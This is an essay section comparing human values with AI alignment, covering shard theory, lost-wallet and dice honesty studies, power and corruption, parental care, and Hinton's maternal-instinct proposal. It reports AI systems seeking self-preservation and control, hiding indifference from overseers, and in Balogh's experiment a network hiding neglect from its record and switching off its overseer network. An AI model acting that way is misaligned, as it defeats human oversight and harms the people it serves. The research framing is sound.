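Most people care about their families, but it is hard to see how genes could cause this directly. As Turner explains in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), genes have to act before the brain has learned anything. A child forms her concept of "family" from experience, probably in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and nobody could predict from her genes which neurons will represent it. So the genes can't contain an instruction to reward thoughts about family. Developers who want an AI to value trees face the same problem, because they can't say before training which weights will represent a tree.

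Genes can work with the senses, whose wiring is much more predictable. For example, they could connect the cells that carry signals out of the eye to a circuit that detects cute faces and triggers a reward. Turner infers that genes supply fairly simple rewards and a general ability to learn, and that a person's values develop from both. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a similar view from Steven Byrnes, who divides the brain into a mostly hardwired "steering subsystem" that sets the rewards and a "learning subsystem" that starts out nearly blank.

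Turner and Pope call their account of this learning "shard theory". CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) illustrates it with friendship. When someone sees her friend smile, her brain registers a reward and strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit him or tell him a joke. After many such occasions, she has a lasting tendency, or "shard", that influences her decisions whenever the friendship is relevant.

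On this account, a person ends up valuing her friend rather than the reward that shaped her. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed someone they love, though someone who wanted only the reward would press it. In the fitness argument, a gap between what shaped a mind and what the mind wants counts as a failure, but here the gap makes her a good friend.

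People blind from birth provide a test of how such learning works. Their brains use several areas very differently from sighted people's brains, so their concept of a person probably forms in a different place. If caring about others relied on a genetic circuit that checked one fixed place, blind people should care less. Turner assumes they don't, which fits everyday experience, but he cites no measurements. A blind child also never sees a smile, so voices and touch must be able to substitute for it. This suggests that the process can reach much the same result without one of its main inputs. But a blind child still has human rewards, a human body and usually a loving family, and an AI might have none of these.

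Critics think Turner underestimates what genes can do. One reader pointed out that genes could in effect store a few crude pictures of a tree, which could be used once the brain had developed to identify the neuron that responded to them most strongly. A later reviewer argued that the brain's older control circuits evolved long before the cortex. The cortex learns partly by predicting signals from those circuits, which would tie its concepts to them automatically. For instance, imagining a dangerous man with a weapon sets off the body's fear chemistry. Turner replied that this was plausible but asked for evidence that it extends to abstract concepts. In 2022 he put the chance that evolution had found such a way around the problem below 4%. By late 2024 he had raised his estimate to 30%, after researchers found a way to steer what a neural network learns into chosen parts of the network.

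Another criticism of shard theory, made in *The heritability of human values* (2022), comes from behaviour genetics. Political attitudes are partly heritable, which seems odd if genes have no access to political concepts. Turner answers that mathematical ability is probably heritable too, although our ancestors faced no selection for algebra. Genes may affect how well or how fast some part of the brain learns without specifying what it learns. *Shard theory*, which compares the theory with psychology and neuroscience, finds that the theory resembles conditioning but leaves out top-down influences. For example, a man might give up meat after reading a philosophy book because his new principle changes what he wants at every meal.

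The mechanism is uncertain, but the disagreement may matter less for alignment than it seems to. If genes work without access to a brain's concepts, developers may not need access either. If genes do have access, developers might be able to copy how they get it. Turner's approach would be of little use only if genes reach those concepts in a way that developers can't copy.

### Lost wallets and hidden dice

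Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019), in *Civic honesty around the globe*, tested how honest people are in ordinary life by handing in 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. A research assistant took each wallet to the counter of a bank, theatre, post office, hotel or public office, said he had found it in the street, and left in a hurry. Each wallet was a transparent card case containing a key, a shopping list and three business cards with the owner's email address. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45. The researchers waited 100 days to see whether anybody wrote to the owner.

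Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. They reported wallets with money at a higher rate in 38 of the 40 countries. The researchers also tried a larger sum in three countries. Separately, they asked 299 members of the public and 279 leading economists to predict the results for the United States.

| Money in the wallet | Wallets reported in the US, UK and Poland | Public's prediction for the US | Economists' prediction for the US |
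|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 73% | 69% |
| $13.45 | 61% | 65% | 69% |
| $94.15 | 72% | 55% | 66% |

Both groups overestimated how often employees would report an empty wallet, and neither foresaw that more money would make them more honest.

Fear of getting caught doesn't seem to explain the pattern. The money had much the same effect regardless of whether other people were present, whether the building had security cameras, or which local US law applied to lost property. More than 98% of the money was still in the wallets that the researchers collected, so employees weren't reporting wallets and keeping the cash. Employees were also 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet if it contained a key, which is valuable only to its owner, so some of the honesty came from concern for the owner. Cohn and colleagues attribute the rest largely to people's dislike of seeing themselves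 as thieves, because survey respondents said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing when it held more money.

Ethics Unwrapped's *Lost Wallet Found Honesty* suggests that the assistant may have influenced the employees, since he had just set an example by handing in the wallet. He was also a witness who could have come back to ask about it. Both problems apply equally to wallets with and without money, so they can't easily explain why money made a difference, but they may have made employees more honest in both cases. The results may also understate honesty, since an employee who never emailed the owner of an empty wallet may have been busy rather than dishonest.

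Gächter and Schulz (2016), in *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies*, used a dice game to test whether 2,568 students in 23 countries would be honest without a witness. Each student sat alone in a cubicle, rolled a die twice inside a cup, and reported the first roll. A report of 1 to 5 earned that many units of money, and a 6 earned nothing. The students knew that nobody else could see the die.

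The researchers couldn't tell which students lied, but they could estimate how many did. A student has no reason to falsely report a 6, so those who report one are almost certainly honest. Honest students roll a 6 one time in six, so the share of honest students is about six times the share who report a 6. If 8% report it, for example, about 48% are honest. The average estimate of the honest share across countries was 49%. By a similar calculation, about 16% would have claimed the maximum payment whatever they rolled.

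That leaves roughly a third who lied by less than they could have. Many of them may have reported the better of their two rolls. If everybody had done this, the average claim would have been 3.47 units, compared with 2.5 if everybody had been honest and 5 if everybody had lied as much as possible. The actual average was 3.17 in countries with relatively little corruption, tax evasion and political fraud, and 3.53 in countries with more. Gächter and Schulz conclude that people want to think of themselves as honest but judge how much bending of the truth is acceptable by what they see around them.

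The reporting rate for wallets ranged from 14% to 76% across countries, and the estimated share of fully honest students from 4% to 87%. Chance probably exaggerates the second range, because with about 110 students per country, the estimate depends on around nine people who report a 6 and could easily be off by 15 percentage points. Even so, humans can evidently turn out much more or less honest in different surroundings.

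About half the students in the dice experiments gave up money they could have claimed by lying without being caught, which is hard to explain if people behave well only when someone is watching. But the experiments provide little evidence about whether any particular person is reliable. If every student were honest half the time, only one in 1,024 would be honest ten times in a row. If half the students were always honest and half never were, half would pass all ten tests. A single report from each student can't distinguish these cases, and the trust argument needs people who are reliably honest. Friendships and careers that last for decades are better evidence that such people exist, though nobody controls the conditions.

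A few people seem to largely lack concern for others. In 2021 Ana Sanz-García and colleagues combined studies covering about 11,500 adults and estimated that 4.5% had psychopathy, a condition marked by callousness, manipulation and lack of remorse. The figure fell to 1.2% when they counted only studies that used the standard clinical checklist. Psychopathy is a matter of degree, so these figures depend on where researchers draw the line. Still, the studies show that the process that makes most people care about others sometimes fails, even with a human brain and a human childhood. Even a 1% failure rate, which would be very good for a school, would be alarming in a process that produced superintelligent AI systems.

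### Conduct under power

A superintelligent AI might be far more powerful than the people it served. The closest human cases are people who hold great power over others, and they have a worse record than the people in the wallet experiment.

Samuel Bendahan and colleagues studied power in 2015 using a version of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money and the others have to accept. Leaders set the payments for themselves and their followers. They could help the group, or take more for themselves and reduce the total. The researchers varied how many followers and how many options each leader had. In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders behaved more selfishly when they had more of either. The second study, with 240 participants, followed leaders over time. The most selfish were those with both high power and high testosterone. Leaders who scored well for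 honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power.

These results seem to conflict with the wallet experiment, where a bigger temptation made people more honest. Perhaps keeping a stranger's wallet feels like theft, while a leader who takes more has permission to choose. If so, giving an agent legitimate authority may weaken one of the feelings that keep people honest. The experiments involved small sums and short periods, though, and a leader who is selfish in a game may be more careful with people's lives.

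Historical cases have much higher stakes but no controls. The case of Leopold II of Belgium comes close to a natural experiment because he held two kinds of power at once. In Belgium he was a constitutional king who needed the agreement of ministers and parliament. From 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State, where nobody could overrule him. His agents there used hostage-taking, killing and mutilation to force people to collect rubber, and estimates of the deaths run into the millions. Belgians who knew only his conduct at home could not have predicted this.

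Dictators such as Stalin and Mao are weaker evidence that power corrupts than they seem, because gentle people seldom win violent struggles for power. Hereditary monarchs did not have to win such a struggle. Jigme Singye Wangchuck became king of Bhutan at 16. Over the following decades he handed most of his powers to ministers, gave parliament the power to remove the king by a vote, and abdicated before the country's first national elections. But around 1990 his government drove out or frightened away about 100,000 people of Nepali descent. He may have been well aligned with the interests of most of his subjects but badly with those of a minority.

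In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes offers Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about 30 years, as someone who had plenty of power and stayed "pretty sane and humble". Lee's critics would dispute this because his government detained opponents without trial. As Byrnes says, Lee's power was also not absolute. No ruler's has been, because even the most feared tyrants depended on soldiers and officials who could desert them.

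The record is therefore a strong reason not to expect powerful agents to behave well by default. But a few rulers have used great power with restraint, so the record doesn't rule out a mind that could be trusted with it. It also contains no clear example of such a mind, because nobody has yet held as much power as a superintelligence might.

### Kindness as an accident

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that humans can be kind but think this was largely luck. *Human Values Are Contingent*, the online supplement to their book, offers a guess at how it happened. Our ancestors needed to predict one another to tell friends from enemies. Their brains were much alike, so the easy way to predict another person was to imagine being that person. This imagining was not fully separate from their own feelings, which may be why people wince when a stranger drops a rock on his toe.

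An AI doesn't start with a humanlike brain that it can use in this way. It has no toes and no nerves for pain, so it has to learn what hurts people as a fact about something unlike itself. Evolution elsewhere in the universe might also have produced intelligent aliens who could calculate degrees of kinship precisely, and who might therefore help only their relatives and feel nothing for anyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about beings like us.

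They think accidents of culture also shaped human morality. Christian belief that all people are equal before God helped end slavery, and they see little evidence that humanity would have reached the same moral view without Christianity or a similar religion. They therefore doubt that developers could make an AI a good citizen by raising it like a child, because human upbringing works by interacting with human brains.

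Soares, in *Niceness is unnatural*, adds that kindness was only one possible way to help our ancestors form alliances. A reputation for honesty, or a mind that others could easily read, might have worked just as well. Many details of kindness could also have turned out differently, such as how long people stay patient and how they protect themselves against cheats. If an AI's version differed in these details, people might not recognize it as kindness.

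All this supports the claim that kindness will not appear in AI systems by default. It is much weaker evidence about whether anyone could build a kind AI, because developers don't have to wait for the same accidents to happen again. Turner points out that human values might come out very differently if evolution ran again from the start, but that nobody intends to build AI that way. Chemists now make penicillin deliberately, even though Alexander Fleming discovered it by accident. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves don't think that alignment is theoretically impossible.

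It is also unclear how humanlike an AI's motives have to be. An accountant, for example, can keep honest books without wincing at her clients' injuries. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* takes seriously the worry about AI systems driven by a complicated mix of alien motives, but considers it less serious than Yudkowsky and Soares do, especially for systems of intermediate ability.

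### Equals who can punish one another

Even the best people have spent their lives among others of roughly equal ability, who could notice bad behaviour and punish it. Human goodness may depend on this. One commenter on shard theory notes that people treat animals, which can't retaliate, much worse than they treat one another. Another observes that people who don't really care about others tend to reveal it, even in situations that are obviously tests of character, and suggests that humans evolved to judge one another in a long arms race. A mind much cleverer than its judges might be able to hide that it doesn't care about them.

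Defenders of Turner and Pope reply that some people do care about the weak. Vegans give up food they enjoy for animals that will never repay them, and many parents are devoted to small children. One defender adds that we can't say whether human kindness would scale up, as the principles of bird flight did, until we understand how it works.

In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes attributes people's willingness to follow rules that nobody enforces to an innate drive he calls Approval Reward. We feel good when someone we like is pleased with us, and the feeling spreads to occasions when we only imagine what that person would think. This is unusual among systems that learn from rewards. If you secretly pressed a reward button every time you noticed a robot following the rules, Byrnes would expect it to learn to want to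 be noticed following them. The human reward responds to a person's own thoughts as well as to visible behaviour, so people who hide a theft from their friends can still feel bad when they imagine how those friends would react.

In his 2026 notes, Byrnes presents his doubts about this as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist observes that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him. A superintelligence could devise lies that nobody would ever detect, so the thought of being caught wouldn't deter it. The optimist answers that Byrnes dislikes getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing in public when he is sure he is right, so his real motive seems to be pride in being honest. People can also care about how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, even though neither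 will report them. Byrnes concludes that some good motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in a mind with the right arrangement of drives. He relies mostly on introspection, so his conclusion is a hypothesis for others to test.

### New situations and manipulation

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, raised a different worry in 2018, that human values probably have weaknesses like those of image-recognition networks. These networks often make absurd mistakes when an image is unlike their training data, or when an adversary has altered it to fool them. Dai calls the human weaknesses "human safety problems."

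These weaknesses could matter even if AI systems were trying to help. The systems might give people so much power, or such unfamiliar choices, that moral habits developed for ordinary life would produce almost random answers. They might invent pleasures far more addictive than today's video games. If someone asked an AI what she would most like, it might search through millions of options and find the ones that exploited flaws in her judgement, much as an adversary searches for a picture that fools a neural network. It might also produce a wrong moral argument that she could not resist. AI systems that were not trying to help could do all these things deliberately.

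Dai's worry weakens the trust argument in two ways. First, an AI that copied human values would probably copy their weaknesses too, and it would face stranger situations than any human has. Second, if alignment means giving people what they want, a system that changes what people want could appear to succeed while doing them serious harm.

Soares expects another kind of change when a mind thinks about its own motives. It may notice conflicts among them, and its final values may depend heavily on how it resolves those conflicts. For example, a person feels driven to rescue a child drowning in front of him but not a child dying far away. On reflection, he might decide to care about both, while an AI with a similar inconsistency might decide to care about neither.

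Turner gives one reason to expect values to be somewhat stable. If you were offered pills that could give you any values, and you fully understood what each would do, you would be unlikely to take one that made you enjoy killing, because killing goes against your present values. This protects people only against changes they can foresee, so it gives much less protection against gradual drift or a manipulator who hides where an argument is leading. These limits are practical reasons for caution, but they don't show that stable good values are impossible, and careful developers could address some of them, for instance by introducing new powers slowly.

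### Saints without a recipe

Suppose there is a person who would stay kind and honest with any amount of power. She would prove that such a mind can exist, but nobody would know how to make another. Her genes, parents, teachers and luck might all have contributed, and her own account of how she became good might be wrong.

One of Turner and Pope's defenders nevertheless finds the variation among people encouraging. Choosing the kindest of 1,000 people takes about ten yes-or-no decisions, since 2^10 is 1,024. If so little selection finds someone noticeably kinder than average, kindness can probably be increased further. The Siberian fox breeders did push friendliness well beyond its original range. But the argument assumes that somebody can identify the kindest person, and that kindness can keep increasing without damaging something else important. For example, a person who felt everybody's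 pain intensely might be too distressed to help anyone.

In principle, a crude way to build an aligned artificial general intelligence is to copy the saint's brain onto a computer in enough detail that the copy thinks as she does. Nobody can do this for a human brain today. If it is physically possible and the copy would keep her character, then at least one artificial general intelligence could be aligned with other people's interests, which would show that alignment is solvable in principle for minds of human ability. But a million copies running at high speed would still face the kinds of situations that Dai worries about.

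### What AI can learn from human writing

Language models may already have part of what makes people trustworthy. They learn to imitate the people whose writing they are trained on, most of whom care about others, so they may acquire some of that concern as well as learning what people want. Byrnes says that language models therefore behave, at least to some extent, as if they had Approval Reward.

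Brazilek and Tidmarsh found some experimental support for the idea that values in text can carry over. They trained one model on documents about animal welfare and another on documents about urban density. The first scored 11 percentage points higher on questions about compassion towards humans, even though its extra documents were about animals. The increase persisted after later training to follow instructions. But the questions measured only what the model wrote, and a model that writes compassionately can still act without compassion when it has something to gain.

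People disagree about whether language models will keep the humanlike habits they inherited as they become more capable. Byrnes reports that pessimists expect these habits to prove fake or brittle, but he takes no side because he doesn't expect language models to develop into general intelligence. He thinks a system that learned mainly from rewards would have nothing like Approval Reward unless programmers deliberately built it in, which nobody yet knows how to do. Yudkowsky and Soares think kindness is much less likely to arise in an AI trained to predict human text and solve artificial problems than in an alien society.

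Human writing also contains plenty of cruelty and fraud, and a model can learn to imitate bad people as well as good ones. Developers still have to make it follow the better examples, even when it could earn a higher score by ignoring them.

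## Evidence from parents and children

Most of the kindness described in language models' training data is between people of similar ability. The main exception is parental care. A newborn can't repay or punish his mother, but she usually looks after him anyway. Writers on AI use this relationship in two opposite ways. In one analogy, the AI is the parent and humanity is the baby, and the question is whether a stronger mind can reliably serve a weaker one. In the other, the AI is the child, and the question is whether people can raise a mind that may outgrow them.

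### Hinton's mother and baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, proposed the first analogy in August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. As Egan reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, Hinton expects any clever AI agent to acquire the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control. He thinks companies' attempts to keep such systems submissive will fail because the systems will be clever enough to get around them. The only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He therefore wants developers to build "maternal instincts" into AI, though he admits he doesn't know how.

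Hinton has repeated the proposal many times since. Balogh's *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) quotes him as saying in November 2025: "We have to make it care about us more than it cares about itself." By the following spring he was recommending AI mothers over AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother" (TechCentral.ie, 2026). After he spoke at a summit in New York, TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) reported a dispute among cognitive scientists about whether AI is a new kind of being or a tool for prediction. In October 2026, Sina's *图灵奖和诺奖双料得主辛顿绝望改口* (2026) reported his warning that humanity is finished if a superintelligent AI ever cares more about itself than about protecting people.

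Hinton also addresses the worry that an AI could rewrite its own code and delete its maternal instinct. In an interview with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he says that most mothers would refuse to switch off their maternal feelings, even if life became easier, because they know their child would suffer. Turner reasons the same way about pills that change a person's values. This is plausible, but nobody has offered mothers such a switch, so there are no data. Hinton claims this only of "most" mothers, and he expects other AI mothers to restrain any that go rogue. That requires the good ones to be able to recognize the bad ones, and to be more numerous or more powerful.

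Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the idea a simplified version of his own. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that LeCun would wire AI systems so that they can act only to achieve the goals people give them, within guardrails that serve as instincts. Some guardrails would be as simple as a rule against waving a kitchen knife near people. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts* reports that the two he considers most important are empathy and submission to humans. Hinton thinks submission will fail, so the two men agree less than LeCun suggests.

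The philosopher Paul Thagard finds a maternal AI implausible because AI lacks the biology behind such feelings. The reply in Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* agrees with his conclusion but says that biochemistry isn't the only problem, because a machine's simulated emotions would be strategic. Thagard may be right if people need the machine to feel love, but alignment requires aims and conduct that reliably serve humans, who are in the baby's position. Nobody has shown that only hormones can produce such aims and conduct. A strategic simulation would still not be enough, because the machine might stop it when its strategy changed.

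### How parental care works

In *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, Harrison Dupré asks whether a "maternal instinct" exists. It doesn't exist in the sense that every woman automatically knows how to care for a baby and wants to, but biologists know a good deal about what makes mammals care for their young. A female rat that has never been pregnant usually avoids pups and sometimes attacks them. According to an illuminem commentary's summary of the research, oestrogen and progesterone prepare a mother's body for birth, while prolactin and oxytocin also activate dopamine pathways in the brain that make her want to nurture her young.

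Parental care can also develop without the hormones of pregnancy. A female rat that has never given birth usually begins to lick pups and carry them back to the nest after living with them for about a week. In 2014 Eyal Abraham and colleagues scanned the brains of 89 new parents, including gay fathers who were raising a baby without a mother. When these fathers watched their infants, the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, responded about as strongly as it did in mothers. Pregnancy is evidently unnecessary for this response, although all these parents already had brains shaped by human evolution.

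The other half of the mechanism is the cues that babies give. Their cries are hard to ignore, and most adults find large eyes and round cheeks appealing. These cues are proxies for "my child needs help", and other animals can have them too, so people also nurture puppies, as LeCun points out. A ewe learns her lamb's smell within hours of birth and drives other lambs away. If her lamb dies, shepherds can dress an orphan in its skin, and she often accepts it. Reed warblers feed cuckoo chicks several times their own size.

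Natural selection favours such care because a child carries half of each parent's genes, so Hamilton's rule weights the benefit to the child by one half. This also explains why a mother's interests differ from her baby's, as the biologist Robert Trivers argued in 1974. Suppose another month of nursing raises the baby's chance of survival by *b* and lowers a future full sibling's by *c*. The mother is equally related to both children, so selection favours a mother who stops nursing when *b* falls below *c*. The baby is fully related to himself and only half related to the sibling, so selection favours a baby who demands milk until *b* falls below *c*/2. If *c* is 1 and *b* is 0.7, selection favours a mother who weans her baby and a baby who still demands milk.

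A mother shaped by selection therefore helps her children as a group, and only while doing so leaves her with more descendants. Where food is scarce or she has no support, this can lead her to abandon a newborn. The Ayoreo parents described earlier completely failed the newborns they killed, but they may not have failed by the standard of natural selection.

### How often care fails

Child abuse and neglect are not rare. In 2022, US child protection agencies confirmed that about 7.7 in every 1,000 children had been abused or neglected, in most cases by a parent. Christopher Wildeman and colleagues estimated in 2014 that one in eight American children has a confirmed case before turning 18. Agencies miss many cases. When Marije Stoltenborgh and colleagues combined studies from around the world, 22.6% of people said they had been physically abused as children, compared with a rate of 0.3% in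 studies that relied on professionals' reports. Definitions vary, and some of the 22.6% would describe harsh smacking.

Fatal failures are much rarer. About 2.7 American children in 100,000 die of abuse or neglect each year. At that rate, 18 years of childhood would add up to 18 × 2.7 = 49 deaths per 100,000 children, or about one child in 2,000. The risk is highest at the start of life, when homicide kills about 7 infants in 100,000 each year. Parents do most of this killing. But parents act mostly in private and their children can't fight back, so these figures also show how seldom parents use their power to kill. A failure rate of one in 2,000 would still be far too high for a single system that looked after everybody.

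The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson argued that parents' care for children depends largely on genetic relatedness. They found that in Canada between 1974 and 1990, stepfathers beat children under five to death at a rate of about 322 per million children a year, compared with 2.6 for genetic fathers. Their explanation was that natural selection shaped parents to reserve their deepest commitment for their own offspring.

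Other researchers dispute both the size of the gap and the explanation. Hans Temrin and colleagues found no excess of killings by step-parents in Swedish records, though Daly and Wilson reanalysed the data and found an excess for young children. In Britain, Gavin Nobes and colleagues put the risk from stepfathers at about 16 times that from genetic fathers, and lower still after adjusting for the men's ages. Stepfathers in these records tend to be young, and many had only recently joined a troubled household. Some excess risk probably remains, but nobody has cleanly separated the effect of relatedness from other differences between the families. Even at the Canadian rate, fewer than 0.1% of stepfathers killed a child in any given year.

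Adoptive parents are a better test because they are unrelated to the child but chose to raise it. In 2007 Laura Hamilton and colleagues compared about 13,000 American families and found that adoptive couples gave their children at least as much time and money as genetic parents did. A Dutch study by Marinus van IJzendoorn and colleagues found a higher risk of maltreatment in stepfamilies but not in adoptive families. Agencies screen adoptive parents, and people who adopt usually want a child very much, so selection partly explains their good record. Kyle Gibson avoided some of this problem by studying parents with both adopted and genetic children, and found that they did not generally favour the genetic ones.

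Genetic relatedness explains why parental care evolved, but a parent can be devoted to a child who isn't genetically related to them. This helps Hinton's analogy, because an AI will share no genes with anyone. It also suggests that choosing carers carefully can work better than relying on whoever happens to be there.

### A partial success for evolution

Parental care doesn't fit the fitness argument's usual description of humans as a plain failure of alignment. Natural selection favored parents whose children survived, and it produced parents who want their children's survival for its own sake, many of whom would die to save them.

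This desire has also lasted through an enormous growth in human ability, without the kind of failure that Soares predicts for AI in a "sharp left turn". Parents used vaccines, incubators and car seats to protect their children, although their ancestors had never seen such things. Nearly half of all children died before adulthood in premodern times, compared with about one in 25 today. As people grew richer, they wanted fewer children, but their desire to keep existing children alive did not weaken.

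Selection probably succeeded in making parents care about their children because a parent sees the child every day, crying is a fairly reliable sign of trouble, and neglect quickly leads to the child's death. Inclusive fitness has none of these advantages. This suggests that a crude outer process can make an agent care about something concrete that it regularly encounters, but is much worse at making it care about an abstract total. "The good of humanity" is more like the total, which is a reason for caution about Hinton's plan. The observation selection effect described earlier also applies to this success.

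### What upbringing can change

The second analogy depends on how much parents shape what their children become. Twin studies try to measure this by comparing identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose identical twins correlate at 0.5 on some trait and fraternal twins at 0.3. Sharing the other half of those genes seems to add 0.2 to the correlation, so researchers attribute twice that, 40% of the variation, to genes. They attribute the remaining 0.1 of the identical twins' correlation to other things the twins share, such as their home, and the last 50% of the variation to experiences the twins don't share, chance and measurement error.

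In 2015, Tinca Polderman and colleagues combined the results of 2,748 twin publications, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million twin pairs, many of whom appeared in several studies. Averaged over all the traits, genes accounted for 49% of the variation and the shared environment for 17%. For personality, most studies find that the shared environment matters even less. Adoption studies tend to attribute less of the variation to genes than twin studies do. In a 2015 review of personality research, Tena Vukasović and Denis Bratko estimated heritability at 47% from twin studies but 22% from family and adoption studies, so the exact division between genes and environment is uncertain.

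Antisocial behaviour is closer to what alignment researchers care about. Soo Hyun Rhee and Irwin Waldman's 2002 review attributed about 41% of the variation in it to genes, 16% to the shared environment and 43% to everything else. In a later study of 561 families, Luke Hyde and colleagues found that adopted toddlers showed more callous behaviour if their biological mothers were antisocial. But this inherited risk had less effect when the adoptive mother gave a lot of praise and encouragement.

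All these percentages describe differences among children whose homes were mostly adequate, so we can learn little from them about the effects of what every adequate home provides. Nearly all children raised in Japan learn Japanese, so upbringing causes almost none of the variation in which language they speak, but without an upbringing they would speak no language. The Romanian orphanages of the 1980s did not provide adequate care. Edmund Sonuga-Barke and colleagues followed children whom British families had adopted from them. Those who had spent more than six months in an orphanage had high rates of social and attention problems into adulthood, though about a fifth had no such problems at any age tested. Differences in honesty between countries, such as those in the lost-wallet experiment, also suggest that a whole society can shape character more than one household's choices can.

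This evidence supports Yudkowsky and Soares's doubt that developers could raise a machine like a child, but it doesn't establish a limit on what training can achieve. Parents can't choose their child's genes, read the child's thoughts or return the child to an earlier age and try again, whereas AI developers control the equivalents of genes and upbringing.

### Raising a model

In 1950, Alan Turing suggested building a machine like a child's mind and educating it, since this might be easier than programming an adult mind directly. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) notes that he divided the job into a "child programme" and an education, and that he expected the teacher to only partly understand what was going on inside the pupil. Modern training resembles this plan, except that language models are first trained on a huge amount of text and get most of their training in good behaviour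 afterwards.

In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) object to teaching values late in training, because they think such values are superficial and users can bypass them with clever prompts. They propose rewriting the training text so that the model meets everything as the experience of a single "I". For example, the text of *Moby Dick* would be presented as a novel that "I" am reading today, and a kind grandfather might explain forestry along with the duty to look after forests. Simple ideas would come before hard ones, and good values would be present from the start. Existing models would do the rewriting, because there is too much text to rewrite by hand.

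Aydin and colleagues hope that skills and values will grow together so closely that nobody can later remove the values and keep the skills. They offer no experiments, and the twin studies give some reason for doubt, because a child's skills and values can develop independently. Intelligent, carefully educated people, for example, sometimes become swindlers. The method also has practical drawbacks, since developers would have to settle on values before training began, and customers could not easily adapt the finished model to other purposes. Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that the method might serve only as an extra layer of safety.

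Drechsler and Plump want values that people can inspect. Their program gives each value a priority, such as 100 for protecting life and 50 for truthfulness. To compare two actions, it finds the highest priority at which they break a different number of rules, and chooses the action that breaks fewer rules at that priority. If an attacker asks where someone is hiding, telling the truth breaks the rule about protecting life and lying breaks the rule about truthfulness, so the program chooses the lie without needing a special exception for attackers. Some rules, such as the one against discrimination, override all priorities. If the rules don't settle the matter, the program reports a tie.

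Drechsler and Plump say that the proof depends on an accurate description of the situation. If another part of the system wrongly labels a manipulative message as honest advice, the program will approve it even though its logic is correct. The program also only chooses between actions. Drechsler and Plump have yet to show that such rules can shape a model while it learns.

### A network that learns to care

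Balogh thinks that somebody has to raise a machine to care before it can act as a mother, so he ran an experiment in which one neural network, the "mother", trained another, the "child", in a tiny simulated world. When people in this world become thirsty and ask for water, the child network has two steps to bring it. It earns 3 points for bringing the water, but it can also earn points from a task of its own, which Balogh compares to a video game that a child would rather keep playing. Sometimes the water is poisoned, and the network must use one of its two steps to replace it.

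Deducting points for harm fails when the network can earn enough points from its own task. If the network loses *c* points for neglecting a thirsty person, neglect becomes the better choice once the task is worth more than 3 + *c* points, so a penalty of 100 stops working when the task is worth more than 103.

Balogh therefore gives care priority over the network's own reward. A separate part of the child network scores every action between 0 and 1 according to the worst harm it would make unavoidable. Harmless actions should score 1, missed requests 0.2 and poisonings 0. If any action scores at least 0.5, a veto rules out all those below 0.5, and the network's own reward decides among the rest. For example, if the water is poisoned and two steps remain, carrying on with the task does no immediate harm but leaves no time to replace the water and serve it. Carrying on therefore scores 0.2,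 and only replacing the water passes the veto.

In the main test, the scores started with errors of up to 0.5, and each update removed a tenth of the remaining error. After 16 updates, the error was at most 0.5 × 0.9^16 = 0.093, below the 0.1 required for the guarantee. Balogh then removed the mother network, added two new people, and raised the reward for the child network's own task from 2 points to 60. The child network caused no avoidable harm in any of the five runs.

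In a second experiment, the child network continued learning under training designed to blur the difference between harmless and harmful words. A safeguard shrank or rejected any update that would have made it worse at telling them apart. The protected networks completed 486 test episodes without avoidable harm. In one run, however, the safeguard rejected 72 of 120 updates outright, so protecting care can evidently slow other learning.

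An earlier test failed against pass marks that Balogh had set in advance. One mark was impossible to meet because it allowed less harm than was unavoidable in the test's world. But one run in five also kept causing avoidable harm, because its scores reflected only the immediate effects of an action. In another trial, Balogh added an action that hid neglect from the record. A network that learned from the record used this action at almost every step, so the record showed no harm while people went thirsty. A network that learned from people's actual condition did not use the action to neglect anyone.

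Balogh also gave the child network a way to switch the mother off during its upbringing. He calculated that doing so gives the network more reward once the reward for care is less than about 0.82 times the reward for its own task. If bringing water is worth 3 points, the task needs to be worth only about 3.7. When the task was worth 6, the networks frequently switched her off.

The experiment shows that learned care can survive the teacher's departure, new people and a strong temptation, at least in a world with 27 kinds of situation and a definition of harm that Balogh supplied. Outside that world, the care fails easily. For example, if two people ask for water at once, the old scores permit unsafe actions. The experiment also doesn't test Hinton's claim that a caring AI would choose to stay caring, because the child network had no way to remove the veto, whereas an AI that could rewrite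 itself might.

### Care that lets go

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik would probably find Balogh's child too obedient. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, she says that people have always faced an alignment problem with their children. Caregivers pass on their values, but they also protect a space for children to explore and invent new values for a world their parents didn't foresee. A good parent accepts that her child may reject some of what she taught him. Gopnik thinks people would owe a truly autonomous AI the same kind of care.

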